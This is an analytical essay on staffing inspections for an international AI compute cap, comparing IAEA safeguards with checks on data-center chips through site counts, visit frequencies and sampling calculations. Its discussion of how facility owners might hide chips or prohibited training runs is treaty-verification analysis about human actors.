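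Yet a site list based on those five companies would leave out the largest AI data center in the world, Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI. The remaining 29% of compute, almost nine million H100-equivalents, belongs to AI companies, firms that rent out chips, Chinese companies, governments and universities. Synergy counts 74 companies building large data centers in the United States, 67 of them outside the seven hyperscale companies that drive much of the growth. Concentration reduces the number of parties a cap body has to negotiate with much more than the number of sites it has to inspect.

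### Why MIRI chose 16 chips

A treaty that covered only the 400 or so largest sites would be far easier to staff. MIRI's general reason for including smaller sites is that many of them could together do one large training run. Anyone who wanted to break a ban would have a motive to avoid large, conspicuous data centers. Scher and Thiergart give sites of 5,000 chips as an example and conclude that monitoring even relatively small data centers may be necessary against a well-resourced state.

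Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would take two years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, long enough to make a violation impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and a few old game consoles would not exceed the limit. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, but they allow that the treaty body might have to reduce it, for instance to 8 H100-equivalents, the level the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes as clearly safe.

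The limit is already well below what outsiders can detect. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a facility that makes no effort to hide is mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and detection gets much worse below that. If the owner tries to hide it, even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents may escape notice. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, 1,000 may or may not be, and clusters below 100 could be quite difficult.

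For clusters of 16 to 10,000 chips, the site count would depend mostly on owners reporting their clusters and authorities checking sales records, with little help from satellites. The number of declared sites would probably be too low at first, and it would rise as the records improved, even if nobody bought another chip.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that capping the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to address distributed training (training one model across several sites) without lowering the limit, since large models need a lot of memory. If that failed, states could lower the limit, but tracking would become harder and more intrusive. The memory cap is much better for staffing, because it need not add any sites to the list.

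*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. The paper does not accept that conclusion for now, but it warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Counting data centers would then reveal little about who was training what.

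### The 2,000-year objection

Others think the limit is much too strict. One critic started from today's largest training runs, which take about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and calculated how long 16 H100s would need for one at half their rated speed:

**5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 6.25 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, or about 1,980 years**

The critic argued that runs of that size have not caused a catastrophe so far, so a treaty could safely exempt somewhat larger clusters. Even if training became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years to match today's best models. Another participant in the discussion added that a cluster that small would not have enough memory for a frontier training run.

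The arithmetic is right for the assumed chip speed, but an H100 is twice as fast in the 8-bit number format that developers now use for training, which cuts the time to about 990 years. MIRI replies that the treaty's ceiling is 500 times lower than the critic's figure. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same 16 chips need two to four years, depending on the number format.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that the ceiling should be low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. Better algorithms also get more capability out of the same compute each year, so Scher and colleagues wanted a safety margin.

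The real disagreement is therefore over the ceiling. Rearranging the earlier formula for training compute gives the size of cluster that can go unmonitored:

**largest unmonitored cluster = training ceiling ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds a violation should take)**

If each chip achieves 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and a violation must take at least two years, a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations gives a threshold of 16 chips. A ceiling of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which would freeze training at today's scale, gives about 8,000. That is close to the smallest size outsiders can reliably find, and would put hundreds of sites on the list. The stricter ceiling would multiply the number of sites by about 50, at least until owners moved their chips. The number of inspectors needed therefore depends on the ceiling, which should be stated with any estimate.

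The higher limit might not last, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold capability constant, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall just as fast, from 8,000 chips to 16 in less than six years. This is one reason their treaty also restricts research on algorithms. Without such restrictions, a cap would need more inspectors every year because it would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters.

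The threshold for counting a data center cannot be lowered indefinitely. In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's post, a commenter considered whether superintelligence might need only 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day. No inspectorate could enforce a ceiling that low, and the commenter concluded that governments should base their plans on not having to enforce one. The same reasoning applies, to a lesser degree, to a threshold of 16 chips. A limit that the cap body cannot check gives the other parties little reassurance, even if it is technically right.

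### Moving chips into fewer places

MIRI's drafts would require each state to bring its covered clusters into declared facilities within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, so inspectors would not have to visit 20,000 server rooms. The facilities would have to be accessible, for example within 12 hours of an airport with international flights. The verifying body could also demand fewer locations, which makes the number of sites partly a policy choice.

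Scher and colleagues would let data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are, provided they could be properly secured and monitored. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move into shared facilities, where their owners would keep the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. They do not specify what would happen to clusters between those sizes.

A worked example that divides the world's 30 million H100-equivalents into three groups shows how much difference this makes. The total and the number of large sites come from the estimates above, while the division of the smaller clusters is an assumption.

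| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Total capacity | Average size | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 26 million | 65,000 | 400 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 million | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 16 to 1,000 | 1 million | 50 | 20,000 |

Without consolidation, inspectors would have to cover 21,400 places, and 93% of those would hold about 3% of the computing capacity. The next table shows what happens when owners have to move their chips.

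| Rule | Places to cover |
|---|---|
| No consolidation | 21,400 |
| Clusters under 1,000 move into new facilities of 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Clusters under 10,000 move as well | 800 |
| As above, but the new facilities hold 50,000 each | 480 |

The first step reduces the count by a factor of 14, because the million H100-equivalents in small clusters fit into 100 facilities. It also removes most of the uncertainty. If the small clusters averaged 25 chips instead of 50, there would be 40,000 of them before consolidation, but their chips would still fit into 100 facilities. After consolidation, the number of sites depends on total computing capacity and the size of the facilities, and both are easier to establish than the number of server rooms in the world.

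It is doubtful that owners could manage this in 120 days. At the efficiency of the largest sites, a million H100-equivalents need about 0.9 gigawatts of IT power, nearly three-quarters of what Colossus 2 draws. Moving the middle group too would raise the requirement to 3.6 gigawatts. Epoch finds that the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is very fast for construction but much longer than 120 days. Unless existing sites had spare room, many chips would have to stay switched off until new buildings were ready.

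Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some new construction might be necessary. The timetable in their appendix is looser than the treaty text. Clusters above 10,000 would come under monitoring from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would have up to two years. They note that any staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

Under this timetable, the number of sites to inspect would rise steeply before it fell. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips and gives inspectors the right to watch. If 20,000 clusters moved over two years, there would be about 27 transfers a day. Inspectors could attend only some of them, or leave the smaller ones to national authorities, but the transition could still need more staff than the permanent system.

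Governments may have other objections to consolidating chips. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in consolidation because it makes chips easier to watch and to disable if a state breaks the agreement. A state that feared an attack would have reason to keep its chips dispersed for the same reason. The United States government might have to use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, and compensate the owners.

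Consolidation also makes each remaining site more dangerous. A server room with 50 chips would need most of a year to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling, but a shared facility with 10,000 chips could reach it in just over a day.

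## Deciding how often to visit, and when to stay

The IAEA bases the interval between visits on how fast a state could turn the material at a site into a bomb. A compute inspectorate can base it on how long a prohibited training run takes. At the largest data centers, a run takes only hours, so no realistic schedule of visits can be frequent enough.

### How the IAEA arrives at an interval

The calculation starts from the significant quantity, roughly enough material for one bomb. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) estimates a conversion time for each kind of material, which is how long a state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a bomb.

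| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times rest on the pessimistic assumptions that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts. They exclude the extra time needed to move the material and assemble the device.

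*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites a rule from the agency's glossary that inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time. The IAEA may accept a longer delay in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity, presumably because such a state would first have to build a secret plant.

The agency derives its timeliness goals from this reasoning, and they determine how often and how thoroughly inspectors check a site. The goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is one month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The agency stopped its inspections in Iran when Israel attacked nuclear sites there on June 13, 2025, and by the end of July it was telling Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue. In late February 2026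 it still had no access to the enrichment plants. Satellite images showed activity at some of the damaged sites, but the agency could not confirm the purpose of that activity without entering them.

One month is longer than the conversion time for most forms of highly enriched uranium, so a state with everything prepared could finish the metal parts for a weapon before the next monthly check. The IAEA accepts some risk of detecting a diversion too late, and a compute inspectorate would have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

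The yearly inventory can expose a state that removes small amounts of material over many months. On the visits in between, inspectors look for the sudden loss of a whole significant quantity. At sites with very little material, INFCIRC/153 limits the agency to one routine inspection a year.

### Setting the frequency for a whole state

The IAEA used to apply the same schedule to every facility of a given type. Its Safeguards Criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995, assumed that any state might have the means to convert diverted material. The agency's newer state-level approach, which ranks the routes to a bomb, lets inspectors visit the same type of plant more often in one country than in another.

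To rank the routes, the agency needs comparable estimates of how long each would take. According to the IAEA's 2025 report, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model secret plant with a standard time for processing one significant quantity. Staff then set a target for each step on a route, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a set period. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states.

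The plan also depends on six factors specific to the state, including the quality of its accounting, how well it cooperates, and whether conditions there allow short-notice inspections and remote data transmission.

A body enforcing a compute cap could use much of this. It could agree on standard assumptions about chip speed, calculate how long a violation would take by each route, and set a target for detecting it. Three routes matter most: misusing a declared cluster, moving chips from declared sites to a secret one, and building a secret cluster from chips that were never registered. Visits to declared sites can address only the first two.

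### How long a prohibited run takes

For compute, the equivalent of the significant quantity is the training ceiling, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the MIRI drafts. An H100 performs about 990 teraFLOP (990 trillion operations) per second in the 16-bit number format. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, which is an assumption, then:

**time = 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (number of chips × 990 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4)**

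This works out at about 700,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), however the violator divides them between chips and hours.

| H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Share of the site's yearly capacity | Visits a year to have one in every such period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | – | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8% | 12 to 13 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 0.8% | 125 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 0.08% | 1,250 |

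These times are somewhat longer than those in earlier sections, which assumed that chips reach half their rated speed or use the 8-bit format. Using the 8-bit format would halve every time in the table. A run on 100,000 chips might take longer than seven hours, because training steps must run one after another. A violator could also use a tenth of the site for three days while the rest does its normal work.

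The time needed for a violation, like the number of sites, depends heavily on the ceiling. If the treaty froze training at today's scale of about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, each time in the table would be 500 times as long. A site with 100,000 chips would then need nearly five months to commit a violation, and an inspector who came every three months would arrive at least once while it was under way. The stricter ceiling both increases the number of sites and makes each one harder to inspect.

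### Missing chips and missing hours

Periodic visits work well against the removal of chips. A stolen chip leaves a gap in the rack, and the gap is still there when the inspector comes. The IAEA's reasoning carries over almost unchanged:

**chips that could complete a run before the next visit = 700,000 ÷ hours between visits**

If inspectors visit once a year, someone who took 80 chips the day after a visit would barely have time to finish a run before the next count. They would need about 320 chips if visits were quarterly and about 960 if visits were monthly. Like the IAEA's conversion times, these estimates leave out the time needed to move the hardware and set it up again, so the person would actually need slightly more chips.

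Someone could also take a few chips from many places. Eighty chips from each of 100 sites would make a cluster of 8,000, which could reach the ceiling in less than four days. The cap body would therefore have to set its target for the whole country. It could also use the IAEA's method of simultaneous inspections, in which inspectors visit several facilities at about the same time so that a state cannot move material from one to another and have it counted twice. Serial numbers would make chips harder to count twice than uranium.

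Misuse of chips that stay in place leaves no such gap. A prohibited run produces a file that the owner can copy elsewhere, and an inspector who arrives the next day cannot tell from the hardware what the chips did overnight. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats verifying how chips are used as a separate task from verifying that declared chips stay in their data centers. It proposes counts and cameras for the second task.

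Enrichment plants are the closest nuclear equivalent. An operator that declares enrichment of no more than 5% might use the same centrifuges to make material for a bomb. The IAEA addresses this risk through "limited frequency unannounced access", under which inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look around, measure radiation and take samples. The samples can reveal activity that stopped before the inspectors arrived. Chips retain no comparable trace once the owner has erased their memory and the logs.

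### Visits at random

A fixed schedule is easy to evade even at a small site. A 29-day run on 1,000 chips just fits between monthly visits. Unpredictable visits are better because the owner never knows when it is safe to start a run.

Suppose that inspectors come on random days, and that anyone who arrives during a prohibited run recognizes it. The chance that at least one visit in a year coincides with the run is:

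**chance = 1 − (1 − length of run in days ÷ 365)<sup>visits per year</sup>**

| Random visits a year | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 52 | 99% | 34% | 4% |
| 365 | Almost 100% | 95% | 25% |

At 1,000 chips, monthly random visits would probably deter most owners. At 100,000 chips, even an average of one visit a day would miss three runs out of four. These are best-case figures for the inspectors, since the owner can save a half-finished run, switch to permitted work while they are in the building, and continue after they leave. Any notice helps the owner further. Under INFCIRC/153, states normally get at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection, even at plants with the most sensitive material, and a seven-hour run could start and finish within that time.

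The IAEA has a more promising method for fuel fabrication plants. The operator sends production data to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors visit at random, at short notice, to compare the entries with the material. Because the operator has to submit the data before knowing whether anyone will check, it cannot adjust the records to suit a visit.

A data center could submit its workloads in the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a similar idea compute accounting. Owners keep a register of what their chips do, and verifiers check it, partly by rerunning some of the declared work. The owners also show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

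If nobody can alter the record, inspectors no longer have to arrive during a prohibited run, because they can check past hours. The number of samples then matters more than the number of visits. At a site with 100,000 chips, such a run takes up 0.08% of the yearly chip-hours. If inspectors picked 1,000 chip-hours at random each year and could always spot a false entry, they would have a 55% chance of finding the run. With 3,000 samples, the chance would be 91%. The calculation is the same whether they check the samples in four visits or twelve.

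Inspectors can tolerate only very small gaps in the accounting, though. An owner who accounted for 99% of the chip-hours at such a site would still have enough left over for 12 prohibited runs.

### Cameras, seals and remote data

The IAEA relies on instruments at many sites, but only 12% of sites sent data to headquarters remotely in 2023. That year the agency had about one camera and 19 verified seals per site. In mid-2025 it had equipment in 59 states.

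These devices are most useful where inspectors cannot go. The IAEA reports that remote data and surveillance helped it keep track of nuclear material in Ukraine when the war limited physical access. A new central store for used fuel near Chornobyl relies on unattended monitors that send data remotely. In Iran, by contrast, the agency was left with only satellite images of the outside of sites.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analyzed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They found that inspectors who work for an international organization use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. For an AI treaty, they propose continuous monitoring of compute as the main method, with visits to investigate anomalies and routine inspections at the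 most important sites.

The finding comes from a two-day research event in April 2026 and shows only a correlation. Treaties between two states often depend on those states' own satellites, which may reduce their need for shared equipment. The finding is still relevant to the choice between MIRI's two drafts. If the United States and China verified each other in parallel, as Scher and colleagues suggest, precedent suggests they would use less remote monitoring, and therefore need more inspectors, than a single international agency would.

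Instruments change what inspectors visit for, and therefore how often they visit. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) considers a system in which mechanisms built into the chips check compliance and inspectors confirm that those mechanisms are present and intact. He roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspection would be at or below what states accept for nuclear safeguards. This estimate depends on secure chip mechanisms, which need further research, and covers only large-scale AI development in data centers.

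If both sides trusted the instruments, a few visits a year could be enough to count the chips, service the equipment and check samples of the record. Instrument failures would add to the number of visits. The IAEA's figure of 99.9% availability counts failures per use. If the monitoring at a data center instead failed for 0.1% of the time, it would be out for almost nine hours a year, longer than a prohibited run on 100,000 chips would take. The cap body would probably have to respond to each unexplained failure with a visit or an order to switch the chips off.

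### Staying on site

If nobody trusts the instruments at a large site yet, inspectors can stay there continuously instead. For example, 30 American arms control inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount.

They were looking for missiles, which are hard to hide. An inspector standing in a data center all night sees the same racks and lights whether the chips are answering users' questions or training a new model. Being there is useful only if inspectors can also see power readings, network traffic and records of the work, and compare them independently. The IAEA uses "continuous inspection" to mean following the inventory and flow of material without a break, by witnessing key operations and recording data. This may or may not require someone to be in the facility at all times.

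Unlike visitors, people stationed on site can still investigate an alarm within minutes, keep the owner away from the monitoring equipment, and approve new training runs on the spot. The proposal by Scher and colleagues requires this kind of approval for medium-sized runs.

Article VII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft also requires continuous on-site verification of chip use, but the agency could do this with instruments instead of people. It would treat sites differently according to how likely they are to do AI work and how sensitive they are for national security. It could also limit the speed of connections between chips, so that the chips could serve users but not train large models. If inspectors could verify this limit, there would be less need to watch every hour.

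The next table lists the headcount settings based on these considerations, using the size groups and average sizes from the previous section. The numbers of visits are judgments based on the calculations above, not figures from a treaty.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Time for a prohibited run at the average size | Visits a year with trusted instruments | Visits a year without them |
|---|---|---|---|
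| 16 to 1,000 (average 50) | 1.6 years | 1 | 1 to 12, depending on size |
| 1,000 to 10,000 (average 3,000) | 10 days | 2 | About 50, at random |
| Over 10,000 (average 65,000) | 11 hours | 4, plus visits after failures | Continuous presence |

For the middle group, 50 random visits would give roughly a three-in-four chance of arriving during a run at a site of average size. A permanent post might be more practical at the largest sites in that group, where a run takes less than three days.

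Consolidation would therefore increase the inspection each remaining site needs. Moving small clusters into shared facilities could reduce the number of sites from 21,400 to between 480 and 800, but every one of them would be in the bottom row of the table. A room with 50 chips that needed one visit a year would become part of a building that needed someone there day and night, at least until the instruments were good enough.

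Owners could avoid that by switching chips off. Under *Article VII*, chips must be powered down if the agency cannot get sufficient assurance about their use, and inspectors or other approved means must continually verify that they stay off. Checking that chips are off is much easier than checking what running chips are doing, because an idle cluster uses hardly any electricity. A seal on the power supply and a meter that reports remotely could replace most of the inspectors, but the owner could not use the chips until better monitoring was available.

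## How many person-days one data center takes

In *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), the IAEA committed to keeping the number, length and intensity of inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. INFCIRC/153 includes the same commitment for comprehensive safeguards agreements and adds yearly ceilings in person-days. These ceilings are a useful first guess at how many person-days it can take to inspect a sensitive site, but a data center needs its own estimate, based on the work inspectors would do there.

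### The ceilings in INFCIRC/153

The ceilings depend on how much nuclear material a site holds or how much it handles in a year, whichever is greater. The amount is measured in effective kilograms, which weight the material by how useful it is for a bomb. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, its mass in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram enriched to 90% counts as 0.81 effective kilograms and a kilogram enriched to 4% counts as 0.0016.

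In the table, E stands for the site's effective kilograms.

| Type of site | Most routine inspection per year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any site with up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection | A small laboratory |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days | Any power reactor |
| Other site with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E person-days, but never less than 450 | 10 tonnes of plutonium: 3,000 |
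| All other sites | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days | Fuel plant handling 500 tonnes of uranium at 4%: 420 |

The model text sets the reactor ceiling at one sixth of a "man-year" of inspection. It defines a man-year as 300 days with access to a facility, so the ceiling is 50 person-days. An IAEA inspector probably has only 25 to 45 such days a year, so reaching that ceiling would take more than one inspector, rather than a sixth of one. The minimum ceiling for a plutonium plant, 450 person-days, would take at least ten.

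The largest allowances are enough to keep inspectors at a site permanently. Staffing one post around the clock takes 1,095 person-days a year, which the square-root formula allows at about 1.3 tonnes of plutonium. According to the IAEA's glossary, the allowances may in practice permit continuous inspection at sites with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

For reactors and sealed stores, the agency adds up the allowances of all such sites in a state. With ten reactors, it has 500 person-days, which it can divide unevenly among them. A state that thinks inspectors are focusing too much on particular sites can ask for consultations. The agency and the state can also agree to change the ceilings, if the Board of Governors finds the change reasonable.

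The average site actually gets perhaps six person-days a year, about an eighth of the reactor ceiling. INFCIRC/153 directs the agency to decide how much of the allowance to use by considering the form of the material, the quality of the state's accounting, how independent operators are of that accounting, and whether techniques such as random sampling can save work.

By some of these criteria, data centers would be easier to inspect than many nuclear plants. Nuclear material in separate items is easier to check than powder or liquid, and chips are separate items with serial numbers. But chips have no equivalent of the effective kilogram, and the nuclear ceilings were a political bargain about nuclear plants. A compute treaty would probably need ceilings too, since owners would want to know the most inspection they could face. Negotiators would have to base those ceilings on an estimate of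 the work inspectors would need to do.

### A visit, step by step

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She rates each tool by its technical difficulty, whether it needs cooperation between states, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start. She takes no position on whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI".

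She works out three of the tools in detail. The first is the IAEA's database of open sources, which collects news, publications and social media posts twice a day for analysts to sort. Independent researchers could build an AI version without anyone's permission, so she rates its feasibility high. The second is voluntary reporting beyond what an agreement requires, which she rates medium because it depends on the goodwill of AI companies. Neither needs an inspector on site, although both could help inspectors decide what to look at.

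A visit begins with the third. Nuclear operators must give the IAEA a physical inventory listing, which itemizes all the material at a site by type, quantity, form and location. Krawec's counterpart for data centers is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" covering chips, host processors, servers, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems. She rates its feasibility low because only a central body with the power to demand such reports could make it work. A compute cap would need such a body anyway, so her main objection largely disappears.

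Inspectors would first check the inventory against the state's declaration and the owner's purchase, delivery and repair records. Then they would walk through the halls to see whether the layout matches the plans.

A data center could hide the theft of working chips by reporting them as broken. The IAEA's glossary warns that an operator can hide a theft of nuclear material in a similar way, behind inventory changes that nobody verifies, such as discarded material. If 1% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site failed in a year, 1,000 chips would be scrapped, and about 80 working chips are enough to complete a prohibited run within a year. Inspectors would have to see the broken chips, or keep them under seal until someone destroyed them.

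*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors look for a random sample of the chips that should be present. This is the easiest step to calculate.

**Checking seals and cameras.** Inspectors check each seal for signs of tampering. If a rack's seal is intact, they may not need to check the chips inside again. But unlike a container of spent fuel, a rack needs repairs, and each repair breaks the seal. Someone has to witness the work or review the footage, then attach a new seal. Inspectors also have to confirm that the cameras still cover every door and that the footage has no unexplained gaps.

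**Examining network and power.** If the treaty limits the speed of connections between chips, inspectors have to check the cables. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. A site with 100,000 chips arranged this way would have 782 groups. Inspectors would check that nobody had added cables between groups, and test the power meters against their own instruments.

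**Reviewing workload records.** Finally, inspectors would compare the owner's account of what the chips did with meter readings, network data and a sample of the work. This would take different skills from the other steps, and probably more time than all of them.

### How many chips to check

The IAEA's glossary gives a formula for how many items inspectors should check:

**n = N × (1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>), rounded up**

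Here N is the number of items, d is the number that would have to be missing for the loss to matter, and β is the accepted chance of detecting none of the missing items. The formula is an approximation, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that an exact calculation changes the sample size by at most three items in every case relevant to safeguards.

The IAEA commonly uses three levels of verification, with a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of finding a loss. The next table applies them to a site with 100,000 chips and adds a stricter level of 95%.

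| Chance of finding the loss | Checks if 1,000 chips are missing | If 320 are missing | If 16 are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (low) | 23 | 70 | 1,385 |
| 50% (medium) | 70 | 217 | 4,240 |
| 90% (high) | 230 | 717 | 13,404 |
| 95% | 300 | 932 | 17,075 |

If each check takes two minutes, looking for a loss of 1,000 chips at 95% confidence takes ten hours, or a little over one person-day. Looking for a loss of 16 chips takes about 71 person-days. The time needed depends far more on the size of the loss inspectors want to catch than on the confidence level.

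It makes more sense for inspectors to look for the loss of enough chips to complete a prohibited run before their next visit than for the loss of 16, the size in H100-equivalents of the largest cluster the MIRI drafts leave unmonitored. Sixteen chips would need about five years to complete such a run, and inspectors would be back long before then. The next table uses the previous section's figures for the larger loss.

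| Visits a year | Loss to look for | Checks per visit | Checks per year | Person-days per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 3,676 | 3,676 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 320 | 932 | 3,728 | 15.5 |
| 12 | 960 | 312 | 3,744 | 15.6 |

Checking chips takes almost the same amount of work per year whether inspectors visit once or twelve times, because shorter intervals allow smaller samples at each visit. Extra visits add travel and preparation but hardly any counting.

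Small samples can also expose a theft spread over many sites. If thieves took 16 chips from each of 63 sites with 100,000 chips each, 300 checks per site would give inspectors a 5% chance of noticing the loss at any given site, but about a 95% chance of noticing it at one or more sites. The cap body would therefore have to treat one missing chip as a possible sign of a larger theft.

The formula assumes that an inspector who checks a missing chip's slot always notices that the chip is gone. An empty slot is easy to spot, but a broken chip with a copied label is harder. If inspectors recognized such fakes only 80% of the time, they would need about 375 checks instead of 300. The IAEA handles a similar problem by using a quick test on most of the sample and a slower, more precise one on the rest.

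A sample taken from the owner's register also can't reveal chips that are not in the register. Under a compute cap, extra chips in a declared building may be as serious as missing ones. Inspectors could choose random positions in the racks instead of random serial numbers, then check whether the register lists the chips they find there. They would also have to look for racks in rooms that the plans show as empty.

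### What happens to the two minutes

The assumed two minutes per check is reasonable only if an inspector can read a chip's identity without opening anything. In an ordinary H100 server, eight chips sit inside a case that slides into a rack. INFCIRC/153 forbids inspectors to operate equipment or direct the staff, so under similar rules they would have to ask one of the owner's technicians to shut the server down, pull it out and open it. At 20 minutes per server, 300 checks would take 12.5 person-days, ten times as long.

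Opening a server lets inspectors check all eight of its chips at once, but how much this helps depends on how the chips were stolen. The site in the example has 12,500 servers. If a thief took one chip from each of 1,000 servers, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding a missing chip by opening 38 servers. If the thief took the same number of chips as 125 complete servers, fewer servers would be affected, and inspectors would have to examine 297 for the same chance. The IAEA has sampling plans for items that come in containers, such as fuel assemblies in baskets, and could adapt them to servers in racks.

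Inspectors can see from the aisle if a server is missing. To hide its removal, the owner would have to put a dummy in its place, ideally one that drew power and gave off heat. Inspectors could therefore look at every rack from outside and open only a few servers to check for dummies.

Owners will object to shutting servers down, because one missing server can interrupt a training run spread across thousands of chips. The lost computing time itself is tiny. Shutting down 300 servers for 20 minutes each loses about 800 chip-hours, while the whole site provides 100,000 chip-hours every hour. Owners would prefer to offer servers that are already idle or awaiting repair, but that would defeat the purpose of a random sample. As a possible compromise, inspectors could choose the servers at random, seal them while they are still running, and open them at the next break in the work.

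Electronic identities could make most of this unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some AI chips, including the H100, contain a private key, a secret number that can be used to prove a chip's identity. Inspectors could send a challenge to all 100,000 chips and compare the answers with the register, so they would not need a sample.

It is unclear how well the keys are protected, and according to the same report, existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. Anyone who extracted a key could make another machine answer for the missing chip. A genuine chip could also answer over a network from a different building, although timing the reply would limit how far away it could be. For now, electronic checks can shorten the visit, but inspectors would still have to find some of the chips in person.

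Newer chips don't change these results much. Each one counts as more than one H100-equivalent, so a site of the same capacity has fewer chips to check, but a thief also needs fewer of them. The two effects roughly cancel out in the formula.

### Checking what the chips did

To check how the owner used the chips, inspectors sample chip-hours, as described in the previous section. A prohibited run takes 700,000 chip-hours, which is 0.32% of what a site with 100,000 chips can provide in a quarter. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one chip-hour from such a run, inspectors need 936 random chip-hours per quarter, compared with 932 chips for the physical count. The two samples are almost the same size because both depend on how large a share of the site a violation needs.

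An inspector can look at a chip in minutes, but establishing what it was doing six weeks ago can take much longer. The most direct method is to rerun some of the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes doing this in a data center that both sides trust not to leak the owner's secrets, which it says would be hard to achieve.

Rerunning could also use a lot of computing. If each declared job ran on 1,000 chips, repeating one hour for each of 936 samples would take 936,000 chip-hours. That is more than the prohibited run the inspectors are looking for, so they would have to repeat much shorter pieces. With one minute per sample, the total falls to 15,600 chip-hours, which a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could finish in about 16 hours.

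Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed an early scheme of this kind. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in the chip's memory. The owner would keep a detailed record of every training run. Inspectors would examine the snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which declared run had produced them. Inspectors would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could build up a large stock outside the system.

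By the sampling formula, if a prohibited run used 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips for a month, inspectors would need to examine the snapshots of only 300 chips to have a 95% chance of including at least one that took part. They could visit after the run ended, as long as the snapshots survived and the owner could not alter them. INFCIRC/153 requires nuclear operators to keep their records for at least five years, and a similar rule for snapshots would give inspectors plenty of time.

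Later work kept Shavit's idea of repeating declared work but looked for stronger protection against tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published in November 2024, describes a separate secure processor next to each AI chip that could save the snapshots, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Its authors thought one version could be ready in less than two years and then added to existing chips, but warned that most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification, so that a failure in one would not be enough to hide a violation.

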